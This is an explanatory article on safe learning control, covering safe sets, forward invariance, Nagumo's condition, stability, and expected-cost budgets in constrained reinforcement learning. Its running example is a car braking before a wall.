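# Safe learning as control theory teaches it: barrier functions, safety filters and model predictive control

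## Systems, policies and constraints: the background

Safe learning control is the study of machines that improve their behaviour from data and must obey safety rules both while they learn and afterwards. It draws on control engineering, which is used to build autopilots and industrial robots, and on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Control engineers call a machine safe if it starts within a set of acceptable conditions and never leaves it, whereas most texts on safe reinforcement learning require only that the harm, averaged over many runs, stay under a fixed limit. Both definitions use the basic vocabulary of dynamical systems.

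### State, input and dynamics

A car drives straight towards a wall. Its state, x, is everything about the present that affects its future motion, which here means the distance p to the wall and the speed v. The state must include speed because a car 30 metres from the wall can easily stop at walking pace but may not be able to at 20 metres per second. The input, u, is whatever the driver or the computer can choose, here the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. In this example, the engine and brakes allow any acceleration from −5 to +3 metres per second squared.

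The dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state. In discrete time, where k counts the steps,

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ).

If the car's computer issues a command every tenth of a second, the rule comes to two lines of school physics, valid as long as the car is still rolling forward:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ − 0.1 vₖ − 0.005 (uₖ + wₖ)

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.1 (uₖ + wₖ)

The symbol w stands for the disturbance, here any acceleration that nobody commanded, such as the push of a gust or the pull of a slope. Engineers also include the model's errors in w. If the brakes deliver 4.8 where the model has 5, the missing 0.2 counts as disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for newcomers to the field, allows two descriptions of w: either it stays inside a known bounded set, or it is drawn at random from a probability distribution. Engineers can use a bound to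 support claims about the worst case, and a distribution to support claims about probabilities.

Physical motion has no steps, and much of the classical theory works in continuous time, where the dynamics give the rate of change of the state, ẋ = f(x, u, w). For the car, dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = u + w. Many results hold only for a narrower class, the control-affine systems, which (leaving out the disturbance) have the form

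ẋ = f₀(x) + g(x)u.

Here f₀ is the motion at zero input and g(x) is the effect of one unit of input, which may differ from state to state. The car has f₀ = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1). Air resistance, which grows with the square of the speed, would make f₀ nonlinear, but the system would still be control-affine because the restriction concerns only how u enters. If the input is instead the angle of the front wheels, the system is not control-affine in a standard model, because the rate of turn is proportional to the tangent of that angle. The restriction is most useful for barrier functions, which certify a set of states as safe, because it turns the safety condition into a linear inequality in u that a small computer can handle many times a second.

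Digital controllers, however, act in steps. In their survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021; published in an Annual Review journal in 2022), Brunke, Greeff and colleagues note that engineers commonly formulate their methods in continuous time but implement them with sampled measurements, often holding each input constant until the next sample. At 20 metres per second and ten samples a second, the car travels 2 metres between commands. A proof that assumes the brakes can react at every instant therefore does not automatically hold for the computer in the car.

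### Policies, costs and constraints

A policy is a rule that picks the input from the state. Control engineers more often call it a controller. "Brake as hard as possible once the wall is within 50 metres, otherwise hold the speed" is a policy, and so is a neural network that maps p and v to an acceleration. Some policies are random and draw the input from a probability distribution. All of these policies need to know the state, and most of the literature assumes that sensors supply it. Brunke and colleagues make that assumption throughout their survey and list imperfect state measurements among the open problems.

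The word "cost" has two uses. A task cost measures how well the machine does its job, for instance by adding up travel time and fuel, and the designer looks for the policy that minimizes it. Reinforcement learning texts usually maximize a reward instead, which is the task cost with the opposite sign. A safety cost, c, measures only harm. For example, c is 1 for a time step in which the car touches the wall and 0 for any other.

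The constraint set contains the states that break no safety rule at this instant. For the car, it is every pair (p, v) with p greater than zero. Speed doesn't matter, so a car one metre from the wall at full speed is still inside the set. The limits on acceleration are also constraints, but on the input. According to Brunke and colleagues, input constraints are typically hard in practice, while state constraints may be soft, meaning that the designer tolerates violations but penalises them. They also count stability among the safety requirements. Roughly, a system is stable if its state stays close to a desired value or returns to it. A car can be stable about its target speed and still hit the wall, so stability and constraint satisfaction need separate arguments.

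### Designing from a model, learning from trials

A control engineer traditionally starts with a model of the machine, taken from physics or fitted to measurements, then designs a policy for it and proves something about how the two behave together. The model is never exact. For example, the engineer may know the weight of an empty car but not the weight of its load. Adaptive control adjusts the policy's parameters while the machine runs, which works when the engineer knows the form of the unknown part and lacks only some numbers. Robust control fixes one policy in advance that copes with every disturbance and model error within a stated bound. A generous bound makes the policy cautious, so a car that must allow for wet roads also brakes early on every dry one. Much of learning-based control uses data to shrink that bound.

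Reinforcement learning usually starts without a model. The program applies an input, observes the next state and a reward, and repeats this many times, shifting its policy towards inputs that led to more reward. The formal setting is the Markov decision process, which describes the machine by the probability of each next state given the present state and input. Schoellig and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the engineer's description, since the dynamics f and a random disturbance w together produce such probabilities. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ), where r is the reward and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Some methods do learn a model along the way, mainly to reduce the number of trials, whereas control engineers want a model mainly because they need one for proofs.

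Learning creates a safety problem during training because the algorithm must try inputs whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. If it only repeated the best input found so far, it would not discover a better one. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, a program learns to swing up and balance a pole hinged to a moving cart, and it can only push left, push right or do nothing. With a set probability, it ignores its current policy and picks one of these actions at random. Its performance fluctuates strongly during training and can get worse for a time. This is harmless in a computer simulation, but a random burst of throttle ten metres from a real wall could cause a crash.

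Roboticists often train in simulation for this reason, then transfer the finished policy to the hardware. Crashes in simulation damage no hardware, but a simulator never exactly matches the friction, delays and sensor noise of the real machine, so a policy that stopped crashing in simulation meets dynamics on which it never trained. One common remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters at random so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. Schoellig and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell in advance how much performance this sacrifices. Training on a fixed set of recordings avoids new trials but can cause distribution shift, where the policy reaches states or chooses inputs that the recordings barely cover. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods and their guarantees lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model. Brunke and colleagues accordingly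 ask for guarantees during learning, to avoid costly hardware failures, and for the final policy, because systems that interact with people need certification.

### Two meanings of safety

In control theory, safety means never leaving a set of states. The set of all states that satisfy the constraints is usually too large for this purpose, because from some of them a violation is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, it has not yet violated a constraint, but a collision is already certain. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set that the car, under a suitable policy, never leaves once it is inside. This property is called forward invariance.

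The other meaning is a budget, where the designer adds up the safety cost c over a run and requires the expected total to stay at or below a number d. Maximising reward under such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose a drive ends at the first contact with the wall, so that a crash costs 1, and d is 0.01. A policy that crashes once in a hundred drives on average meets the budget but fails the set requirement. A policy that always stays inside a crash-free set has a total cost of zero, so it meets every budget. The set requirement is therefore stricter, and meeting it usually takes more knowledge of the machine.

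Which meaning a student meets depends a good deal on the department. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents the foundations of its subject as Markov decision processes followed by constrained ones, in which the agent maximises reward while each expected cost stays under its limit. Schoellig and colleagues, most of whom work at institutes for control and robotics, begin with stability and invariant sets and give the expected-cost budget a few lines under the heading "Relaxed Safety Formulations". When Brunke and colleagues looked for recent surveys of safe learning control, they found that each covered either the control-theoretic side or the reinforcement learning side, and they wrote theirs partly to supply a common vocabulary. The notation alone can hide how much the two literatures share:

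| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| state x | state s |
| input u | action a |
| dynamics f with disturbance w | transition probabilities |
| controller | policy |
| cost, to minimise | reward, to maximise |

This division is a matter of habit, and some work crosses it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways reinforcement learning researchers write a safety constraint. One of the most popular limits the expected total cost, partly because this has the same mathematical form as the expected reward, so existing methods carry over. Another requires the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability one, and the survey relates this formulation to the barrier functions of control theory.

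### Proof and test record

A guarantee is a statement with a proof, for example that a car starting from any state in a certain set and following a certain policy never reaches the wall. The proof covers all the starting states in the set and all the disturbances within the bound, including combinations that nobody has tried. A test record is a count of what happened in the drives that were made, for example that the car never reached the wall in a thousand drives. If those drives were independent and future drives resemble them, zero crashes in a thousand gives 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A car that makes several thousand trips could still crash several times at a rate below that limit, and the estimate no longer applies when the roads change.

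Brunke and colleagues report a test record of this sort from their own benchmark. In simulation, they trained a cart to balance a pole without leaving a permitted stretch of track. They compared three versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. One was plain, one added a penalty for coming close to the limit, and one added a layer that corrects risky inputs. They repeated the training with ten random seeds. The two modified versions ended up performing equally well, with far fewer violations than the plain algorithm, and the correcting layer did better than the penalty. These results help in choosing between the methods, but they don't guarantee that the next run will be safe, and the layer needed careful tuning to achieve them.

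Proofs have their own weakness, because each one depends on its assumptions. For example, a policy might start full braking 45 metres from a wall, with a proof that a car travelling at 20 metres per second or less will stop in time. The proof assumes that the brakes slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. On a slippery road where the brakes achieve only 2, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 15 metres per second, even though the proof contains no mistake. Brunke and colleagues simulated a similar mismatch with a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They gave its planning controller a model whose mass and moment of inertia were 150 per cent of the true values. The controller predicted a shallow path at full thrust, but the drone was lighter than its model and quickly broke its position limit.

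They write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. The literature often assumes that the disturbance stays inside a known set and that the true dynamics are Lipschitz continuous with a known constant, which means that a change in state or input changes the outcome by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Both assumptions are difficult to verify before the robot operates. For the car, the figure of 5 metres per second squared comes in practice from a test track, so the proof about the wall depends on how the brakes performed in that test.

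## Safe sets and forward invariance

A set S of states is forward invariant under a policy π if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. In symbols, x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, where x(t) is the state at time t when the input is u = π(x). Many texts call such a set "positively invariant". Invariance depends on both the set and the policy, so changing the policy can destroy it.

The set S is control invariant if, from each of its states, some allowed input sequence keeps the state in S forever. This property depends only on the set and the system, not on the choice of policy. For discrete time, Schoellig and colleagues require that every state x in S have an allowed input u that puts the next state in S. This one-step condition is enough because the next state then has such an input too, and so does every state after it.

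A safe set is a control-invariant set that lies inside the constraint set. According to the overview *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a controller can guarantee the constraints for all time if and only if the state lies in such a set. The "if" follows from the definition. For the "only if", suppose that some sequence of inputs satisfies the constraints forever from a given state. The states along that trajectory form a control-invariant set that contains the starting state.

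### The braking car

The car and the wall from the previous section show how a safe set differs from a constraint set. To keep the arithmetic short, the car now has weaker brakes, and its velocity is negative when it approaches the wall. It has position p, velocity v and acceleration u, the wall stands at p = 0, and

dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, |u| ≤ 1,

in metres and seconds. Control texts call this system the double integrator. The constraint set is p ≥ 0, so the car may touch the wall but not go through it.

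Suppose v is below 0 and the driver brakes fully, with u = 1. After t seconds the velocity is v + t and the position is p + vt + t²/2. The car stops at t = −v, and substituting this time gives a stopping position of p − v²/2. The position falls until then, so the car stays on the right side of the wall exactly when

p ≥ v²/2.

No other input can rescue a car that fails this test. Since u never exceeds 1, the position at time t is at most p + vt + t²/2 whatever the driver does, and at t = −v that bound is negative. When v is zero or positive, the car is not approaching, and p ≥ 0 is enough. The largest safe set is therefore

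S = {(p, v) : p ≥ 0, and p ≥ v²/2 if v < 0}.

If the maximum braking deceleration is a instead of 1, the condition becomes p ≥ v²/(2a). For a speed of 20 and a maximum deceleration of 5, this gives the 40 metres found earlier.

At p = 2 and v = −2, the car needs 2²/2 = 2 metres to stop, so it comes to rest against the wall. At p = 2 and v = −2.5, it needs 3.125 metres. Under full braking its position is 2 − 2.5t + t²/2, which reaches zero at t = 1, and the car hits the wall at 1.5 metres per second. The car had broken no constraint at the start, and a monitor that checked only p ≥ 0 would raise no alarm before the impact.

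S is forward invariant under the policy "brake fully whenever v is negative, otherwise coast". Under "always coast", a car that starts at (2, −2) hits the wall after one second, so S is not forward invariant under that policy.

*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) uses the same system to expose a circular argument. The argument assumes that some policy keeps the state inside a set and concludes that the set is forward invariant under that policy. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that such a policy exists. Kim applies the argument to the set p ≥ 0, with the car starting at the wall and moving towards it at the speed of light. Under the assumption, the car counts as safe, although no acceleration between −1 and 1 can stop it from passing through the wall at once.

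The safe set is smaller than the constraint set because the car has momentum. If the input were the velocity, dp/dt = u, the car could stop instantly and every state with p ≥ 0 would be safe. Engineers often model robot arms this way because a fast inner controller tracks the commanded joint speeds. Kim objects to papers that state their theory for machines in general but demonstrate it only on such models, where the machine can always stop and stay safe as long as the obstacles don't move.

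### Nagumo's condition

The braking formula came from solving the equations of motion, which is rarely possible for a real machine. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a test for forward invariance that does not require solving them. It uses only the velocity of the state at the edge of the set.

Fix a policy, so that the dynamics read ẋ = f(x), and suppose that each starting state has exactly one trajectory, which exists for all time. Let S be a closed set, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Nagumo's theorem is that S is forward invariant if and only if

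f(x) ∈ T(x) for every x in S.

T(x) is the tangent cone of S at x. It contains a direction d if

lim inf (τ → 0⁺) dist(x + τd, S)/τ = 0,

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of S. In other words, there are arbitrarily short steps τ in direction d that miss S, if at all, by a distance that is negligible beside τ. In the interior of S every direction passes, so the condition matters only on the boundary. There, as *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) puts it geometrically, the velocity must point into the set or along its edge. If S consists of the states where a smooth function h is non-negative, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the test becomes ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0. Control barrier functions build on this inequality.

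The general definition is useful for sets with corners, where there is no single gradient to check. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, take the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + αx₂, ẋ₂ = −βx₁ − x₂,

in which α and β are unknown constants between 0 and 1, and the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. On the right edge x₁ = 1, so ẋ₁ = −1 + αx₂, which is never positive, and the state cannot cross to the right. At the top right corner the velocity is (−1 + α, −1 − β), which points down and never to the right. The other edges and corners work the same way. A few lines of algebra thus prove forward invariance for every α and β in the range.

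Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, proves the theorem by adapting Euler's method, which approximates a trajectory by short straight steps. Each step starts at a point x in the set and follows the velocity f(x), and Aubin then moves the end point to the nearest point of the set. This correction is small compared with the step because the velocity lies in the tangent cone. As the steps shrink, the corrected path converges to a true trajectory that never leaves the set.

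This argument shows that one trajectory stays in the set, but others from the same state may leave. Take ẋ = √|x| and the set x ≤ 0. At x = 0 the velocity is zero, so the tangency condition holds, and the trajectory x(t) = 0 stays in the set. But x(t) = t²/4 also solves the equation from the same start, and it leaves immediately. Aubin therefore calls a set viable if at least one trajectory from each of its states stays inside, and invariant if all of them do. The two properties coincide when trajectories are unique, as they are if f is Lipschitz continuous near every state. This is one reason papers on safe control often require Lipschitz policies.

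For a machine with inputs, the corresponding test for control invariance requires that at each boundary point some allowed input gives a velocity in the tangent cone. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) states the condition in this form as a basis for filtering the actions of robots that have learned from demonstrations. The car's constraint set fails this test. At p = 0 and v = −1, the position changes at a rate of −1 whatever the value of u, so no input can keep the car in the set.

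The set S passes. Let m = p − v²/2 be the car's margin, the distance that would remain after full braking. Its rate of change is

dm/dt = v − vu = v(1 − u).

While the car approaches the wall, v is negative and this rate is below zero for every input except u = 1, so on the curve m = 0 only full braking keeps the car in S. Strictly inside S, the driver can choose any input for a short time without leaving the set.

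That freedom shrinks when a computer issues the commands in steps. At p = 2.05 and v = −2, the car has a margin of 5 centimetres. If the computer lets it coast for a tenth of a second, it reaches p = 1.85 at the same speed and still needs 2 metres to stop. It has left S without being on the boundary at any sampling instant. A digital controller therefore has to use the one-step form of the definition and check whether the next state will be in S.

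### The largest safe set

Most constraint sets contain many safe sets. For the car, the parked states (v = 0) form one. Another consists of the states with v ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0, plus those with v < 0 and p ≥ v², and it works for a driver who never uses more than half the brakes. A proof based on a small safe set is as valid as one based on a large set, but the machine must avoid states that it could have handled.

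There is always a largest safe set, because any union of control-invariant sets is control invariant. A state in the union belongs to at least one of the original sets, and some input sequence keeps it in that set and so in the union. The union of all safe sets is therefore a safe set that contains every other. As *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) points out, the same argument holds under a bounded disturbance if each set can be kept invariant for every disturbance within the bound.

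Aubin calls this largest set the viability kernel and defines it as the set of states from which at least one trajectory satisfies the constraints forever. For the braking car the kernel is S, since the derivation above showed that a violation is unavoidable from every state outside S. Aubin also defines a kernel for a finite time T, the set of states from which the constraints can be satisfied for at least T seconds. The state (2, −2.5) belongs to this kernel for every T up to 1, but not for any larger T. A half-second test drive could therefore start from this state and end without a violation, even though a later one is unavoidable.

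The kernel can have a complicated shape, so engineers often look for an ellipsoid or another simple shape inside it. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) notes that a largest control-invariant ellipsoid need not exist, because the union of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid. The designer then has to choose a criterion for the set, such as how far it extends in a direction that the task requires. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a numerical method, approximates the kernel itself, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables.

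The kernel also depends on the input limits. A set that is control invariant for weak brakes remains so for strong ones, because the driver doesn't have to use the extra force. The reverse isn't always true, as in the slippery road example in the previous section, so engineers have to compute the kernel for the weakest brakes they are willing to assume.

These ideas reached control engineering slowly. According to Aubin, Nagumo's theorem was apparently forgotten, and other mathematicians rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years. Aubin developed the theory of kernels in his book *Viability Theory* (1991). Blanchini and Miani trace much of the engineering work to research on dynamic games in the early 1970s, which control engineers later abandoned because computers were then too weak for it. Blanchini's survey *Set invariance in control* (*Automatica*, 1999) is a standard reference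 and links invariant sets with stability and constrained control.

### Invariance and stability

Control courses usually teach stability before safety, and the two are easy to confuse. Stability is a property of an equilibrium, a state where the machine stays if nothing disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The usual proof, due to Aleksandr Lyapunov, uses an energy-like function V that is zero at the equilibrium, is positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the trajectories converge.

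If a Lyapunov function V never increases along trajectories, every set of the form {x : V(x) ≤ c} is forward invariant, because a trajectory that starts where V ≤ c can never reach a state where V > c. Yu's open textbook chapter in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots* includes the proof as an exercise.

Invariance does not require stability, however. Under the policy u = 0, the states with p ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 form a forward invariant set. A car in this set rolling away from the wall at one metre per second stays safe forever but never settles. Blanchini and Miani give a broader class of examples, the positive systems, whose state variables remain non-negative if they start that way. In a population model, for example, the non-negative states form a forward invariant set whether the population dies out, levels off or grows without bound.

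A stable system can also violate its constraints. Suppose an engineer wants the car to park half a metre from the wall and chooses the policy

u = −(p − 0.5) − 0.2v,

which acts like a spring that pulls the car towards p = 0.5, with a weak damper. The parking position is asymptotically stable. But if the car starts at rest at p = 1.5, it overshoots like any weakly damped spring and would swing to p ≈ −0.23, so it hits the wall on the way. The starting state was in S, since a car at rest is always safe under a suitable policy, and the input never exceeded its limits. Yu's chapter grants that convergence to a safe point makes a system safe eventually, but the crash happens before then.

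The Lyapunov function shows which starting states would have been safe. With V = (p − 0.5)²/2 + v²/2, the spring terms cancel and dV/dt = −0.2v², so V never increases. The sets V ≤ c are discs around (0.5, 0) in the plane of p and v, and the car stays in any disc it starts in. The disc of radius 0.5 touches the line p = 0 but doesn't cross it, so the car is safe from every state in that disc. The start at p = 1.5 lies on the circle of radius 1, which extends beyond the wall. An engineer who has proved stability therefore still has to find a forward invariant set that satisfies the constraints.

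### Several obstacles at once

The union of two control-invariant sets is control invariant, but their intersection may not be, because the inputs that keep the state in one set may drive it out of the other. If both sets are invariant under the same fixed policy, their intersection is too, since a state that starts in both sets stays in both.

A motorboat that cannot stop moves forward at one metre per second and can shift sideways by at most one metre per second. Five metres ahead, one barge blocks the water from the boat's present line to 10 metres left of it, and another blocks the water from that line to 10 metres right. The boat could avoid either barge alone by steering away from it. To avoid both, it would have to shift more than 10 metres sideways in five seconds, but it can shift only 5. Its state is in the largest safe set for each barge alone, yet a collision is certain, so the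 intersection of the two sets is not control invariant.

Some intersections of safe sets are still control invariant. If the braking car has a second wall behind it, the intersection of the safe sets for the two walls is control invariant, because braking to a halt protects the car from both. But the designer has to prove invariance for each combination of sets. A robot with a separate safety certificate for every object in the room may have no input that satisfies all of them.

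### When some rules matter more than others

A state is either in the safe set or outside it, and the theory does not rank the states outside. The car at (2, −2.5) will hit the wall whatever the driver does. It arrives at 1.5 metres per second under full braking and at 2.5 if it coasts, with almost three times the kinetic energy. Braking is clearly better, but both trajectories leave the constraint set, so forward invariance gives no reason to prefer either.

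The same difficulty arises when a machine must sometimes break a minor rule. Suppose a van rounds a bend and meets a fallen tree in its lane, too close for it to stop in time. The other lane is empty, but a solid line separates the two. If the constraint set forbids both crossing the line and hitting the tree, the van's state lies outside every safe set, and crossing the line counts the same as hitting the tree. If the designer leaves the line out of the constraints, the state lies in a safe set because the van can swerve without violating a constraint. But then the safety condition doesn't keep the van in its lane during ordinary driving.

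Designers usually respond by making the minor rule soft. Schoellig and colleagues describe the standard method, which replaces a hard constraint g(x, u) ≤ 0 with g(x, u) ≤ ε, where ε ≥ 0 is the amount of violation, and adds a penalty λ₁ε + λ₂ε² to the controller's task cost. In convex problems, a large enough λ₁ ensures that the controller breaks the rule only when it cannot be satisfied. The van's designer cannot apply this result directly, because steering around a tree is not a convex problem. The average of a path to the left and a path to the right runs into the trunk.

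The penalties supply the missing ranking, since a more serious rule gets a higher λ, but the designer has to choose the values. Kim warns against extending penalties to the serious rules. If a collision only adds a penalty, the controller can accept one for the sake of speed or comfort, and Kim calls such systems "safety-informed" at best. For the van, avoiding the tree would therefore remain a hard constraint, with a safe set and a proof, while crossing the painted line would add a penalty.

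## Expected-cost budgets, chance constraints and levels of safety

A penalty for crossing the painted line leaves open how often the van will cross it. The designer could instead set a limit, such as one crossing in ten trips on average, and look for the best policy that respects it. This is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) from the first section, which in full reads:

maximise R(π) = E[Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ)]

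subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵏ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d.

Both sums run over all steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The expectation E averages over the starting states, the disturbances and any randomness in the policy π. The safety cost c is zero or positive, and d is the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows several costs, each with its own limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) lists two variants, one that limits the average cost per step and one that requires the total cost to stay under a limit with at least a stated probability.

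The definition needs no model of the dynamics, because an engineer can estimate C(π) by running the policy many times and averaging the total cost. It also works for random disturbances that have no upper bound. If the gusts that push the car towards the wall follow a normal distribution, there is always some chance of a gust stronger than the brakes, so no policy can rule out a collision. Each policy still has a finite expected cost that the designer can compare with d.

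### Occupation measures and randomised policies

If the states and inputs are finite in number and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve a CMDP exactly as a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The unknown in this programme is the policy's occupation measure,

ρ(x, u) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ Pr(xₖ = x, uₖ = u),

which is the discounted share of time that the machine spends in state x while applying input u. The expected reward and the expected cost are both linear in ρ, so the problem becomes

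maximise Σ ρ(x, u) r(x, u)

subject to Σ ρ(x, u) c(x, u) ≤ (1 − γ)d, ρ ≥ 0, and for every state x′

Σᵤ ρ(x′, u) = (1 − γ)μ(x′) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, u) ρ(x, u).

Here μ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the transition probabilities. The last line is a conservation law requiring the time spent in x′ to equal the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states. Once the computer has found the best ρ, the policy is to choose u in state x with probability ρ(x, u) / Σᵥ ρ(x, v).

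This policy is stationary, so it depends only on the current state, but it may have to be random. Suppose a van makes a single trip by one of two routes. The fast route has a reward of 2 and an expected harm of 0.03, and the slow one has a reward of 1 and an expected harm of 0.01. With a harm budget of 0.02, a deterministic policy must take the slow route. A policy that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected harm of exactly 0.02 and an expected reward of 1.5. Ordinary Markov decision processes, which have no such budget, always have a deterministic optimal policy. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal stationary policy that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one budget, the policy therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

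*Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) extends the linear programme and the optimality of stationary policies to countably many states. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states for this method, and its transition probabilities are rarely known. Most safe reinforcement learning therefore relies on a different part of the theory.

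### Lagrange multipliers and the duality gap

Instead of enforcing the budget directly, an algorithm can charge the policy a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of harm above it. This gives the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The maximum, D(λ), is never smaller than the best reward achievable within the budget, because L is at least as large as the expected reward for any policy that meets the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises D(λ). The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best reward achievable within the budget.

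For the van's two routes, D(λ) is the larger of 2 − 0.03λ and 1 − 0.01λ, plus 0.02λ. It is smallest at λ = 50, where it equals 1.5. This is the reward of the coin-tossing policy, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds in general, including for continuous states and inputs, if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the budget with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because R and C are not concave or convex functions of the policy, and non-convex problems usually have a gap. The proof again uses occupation measures. The average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which, together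 with Slater's condition, makes the duality gap zero. For the van, the best reward rises linearly from 1 to 2 as the budget grows from 0.01 to 0.03, and the slope of 50 is the optimal λ.

The theorem covers all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can approximate every policy to within ε, the error in the occupation measure is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so the network has to be accurate if distant costs matter.

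Even when the duality gap is zero, the right multiplier may not produce the right policy. At λ = 50 the two routes have the same weighted reward r − λc, so the learner has no reason to prefer the even mixture. At 49 it always takes the fast route and breaks the budget, and at 51 it always takes the slow one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines such limits of learning from weighted rewards and rules out non-convexity as their cause, since the gap is zero. It proposes adding the current λ to the state, so that the policy can change its behaviour as λ changes.

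Slater's condition also limits how large λ can be. If a policy meets the budget with a margin m, then λ is at most the reward that this policy gives up, divided by m. The slow route has a margin of 0.01 and gives up 0.5, which again gives 50. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the bound grows without limit. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) includes a bound of this kind. Finite problems do not need the condition, because a linear programme with an optimal solution never has a duality gap. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* approximates an infinite problem by finite ones, also without a condition of this type.

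### Budgets during training

A common way to train a policy under a budget d is to adjust the penalty weight λ during training. After each policy update, the algorithm raises λ if the measured cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below d. Such primal-dual methods aim for a policy that meets the budget at the end of training, but the policies along the way may exceed it. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) measures this excess as "cost regret", the sum of the expected violations over all of training.

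Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. Starting from a policy π that meets the budget, CPO looks for a better policy π′ that chooses similar inputs. It uses data from π to predict the cost of π′. The prediction contains an error because π′ will visit somewhat different states, but the error has a limit:

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

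Here δ is the largest average Kullback–Leibler divergence that CPO allows between the two policies. From any state, if π′ picks one input and π picks all later ones, the expected cost changes by at most ε.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If c never exceeds 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that meets the budget exactly at every step, but the updates would be too small for practical training. The algorithm they run is a further approximation that uses linearised costs estimated from a limited number of runs. If an update breaks the budget and the next approximate problem has no solution, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing the cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO. Its bound has the same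 factor (1 − γ)², and its analysis also leaves out estimation error. *ACPO* (2023) provides a counterpart for costs averaged over time without discounting.

CPO did better in simulation than its theory guarantees. Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle but assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe region. CPO kept the cost near its limit, while a primal-dual method often overshot or undershot. A four-legged robot trained by the primal-dual method roughly met its limit until around iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the method could raise the penalty on it. Fixed penalties did worse still. With a penalty weight of 1 the robot ignored the safe region, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

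Another approach is to train against a slightly smaller budget, so that the policy's expected cost stays within the real budget despite the remaining error. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves that this works under a stronger version of Slater's condition. "Zero constraint violation" here means that the final policy's expected cost does not exceed the budget, so a robot following that policy may still hit a wall.

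### What an average permits

Suppose the budget is an expected cost of 25 per run. One policy causes a cost of 25 in every run, perhaps from minor scrapes. Another causes no cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 2,500 in the other. Both have a mean cost of 25, so a CMDP treats them as equally safe.

The budget does limit how often very high costs can occur. Because costs are never negative, the probability that the total is at least a is at most d/a (Markov's inequality). With d = 25, a cost of 2,500 or more can occur in at most 1 per cent of runs, so no policy within the budget can incur costs that large more often than the second policy does. A designer who finds the second policy unacceptable can lower d, but then the first policy also exceeds the budget.

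Rare costs are also hard to measure. If the rare failure costs 10,000, the true mean is 100, four times the budget. But a batch of 100 runs contains no failure with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the estimated mean cost is then zero.

Averaging can hide harm even when the dynamics are deterministic, because C(π) also averages over starting states. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained policies to balance a double pendulum in a simulation where good performance and safety conflicted. CPO and a primal-dual method both met the budget on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and some runs went far over the limit.

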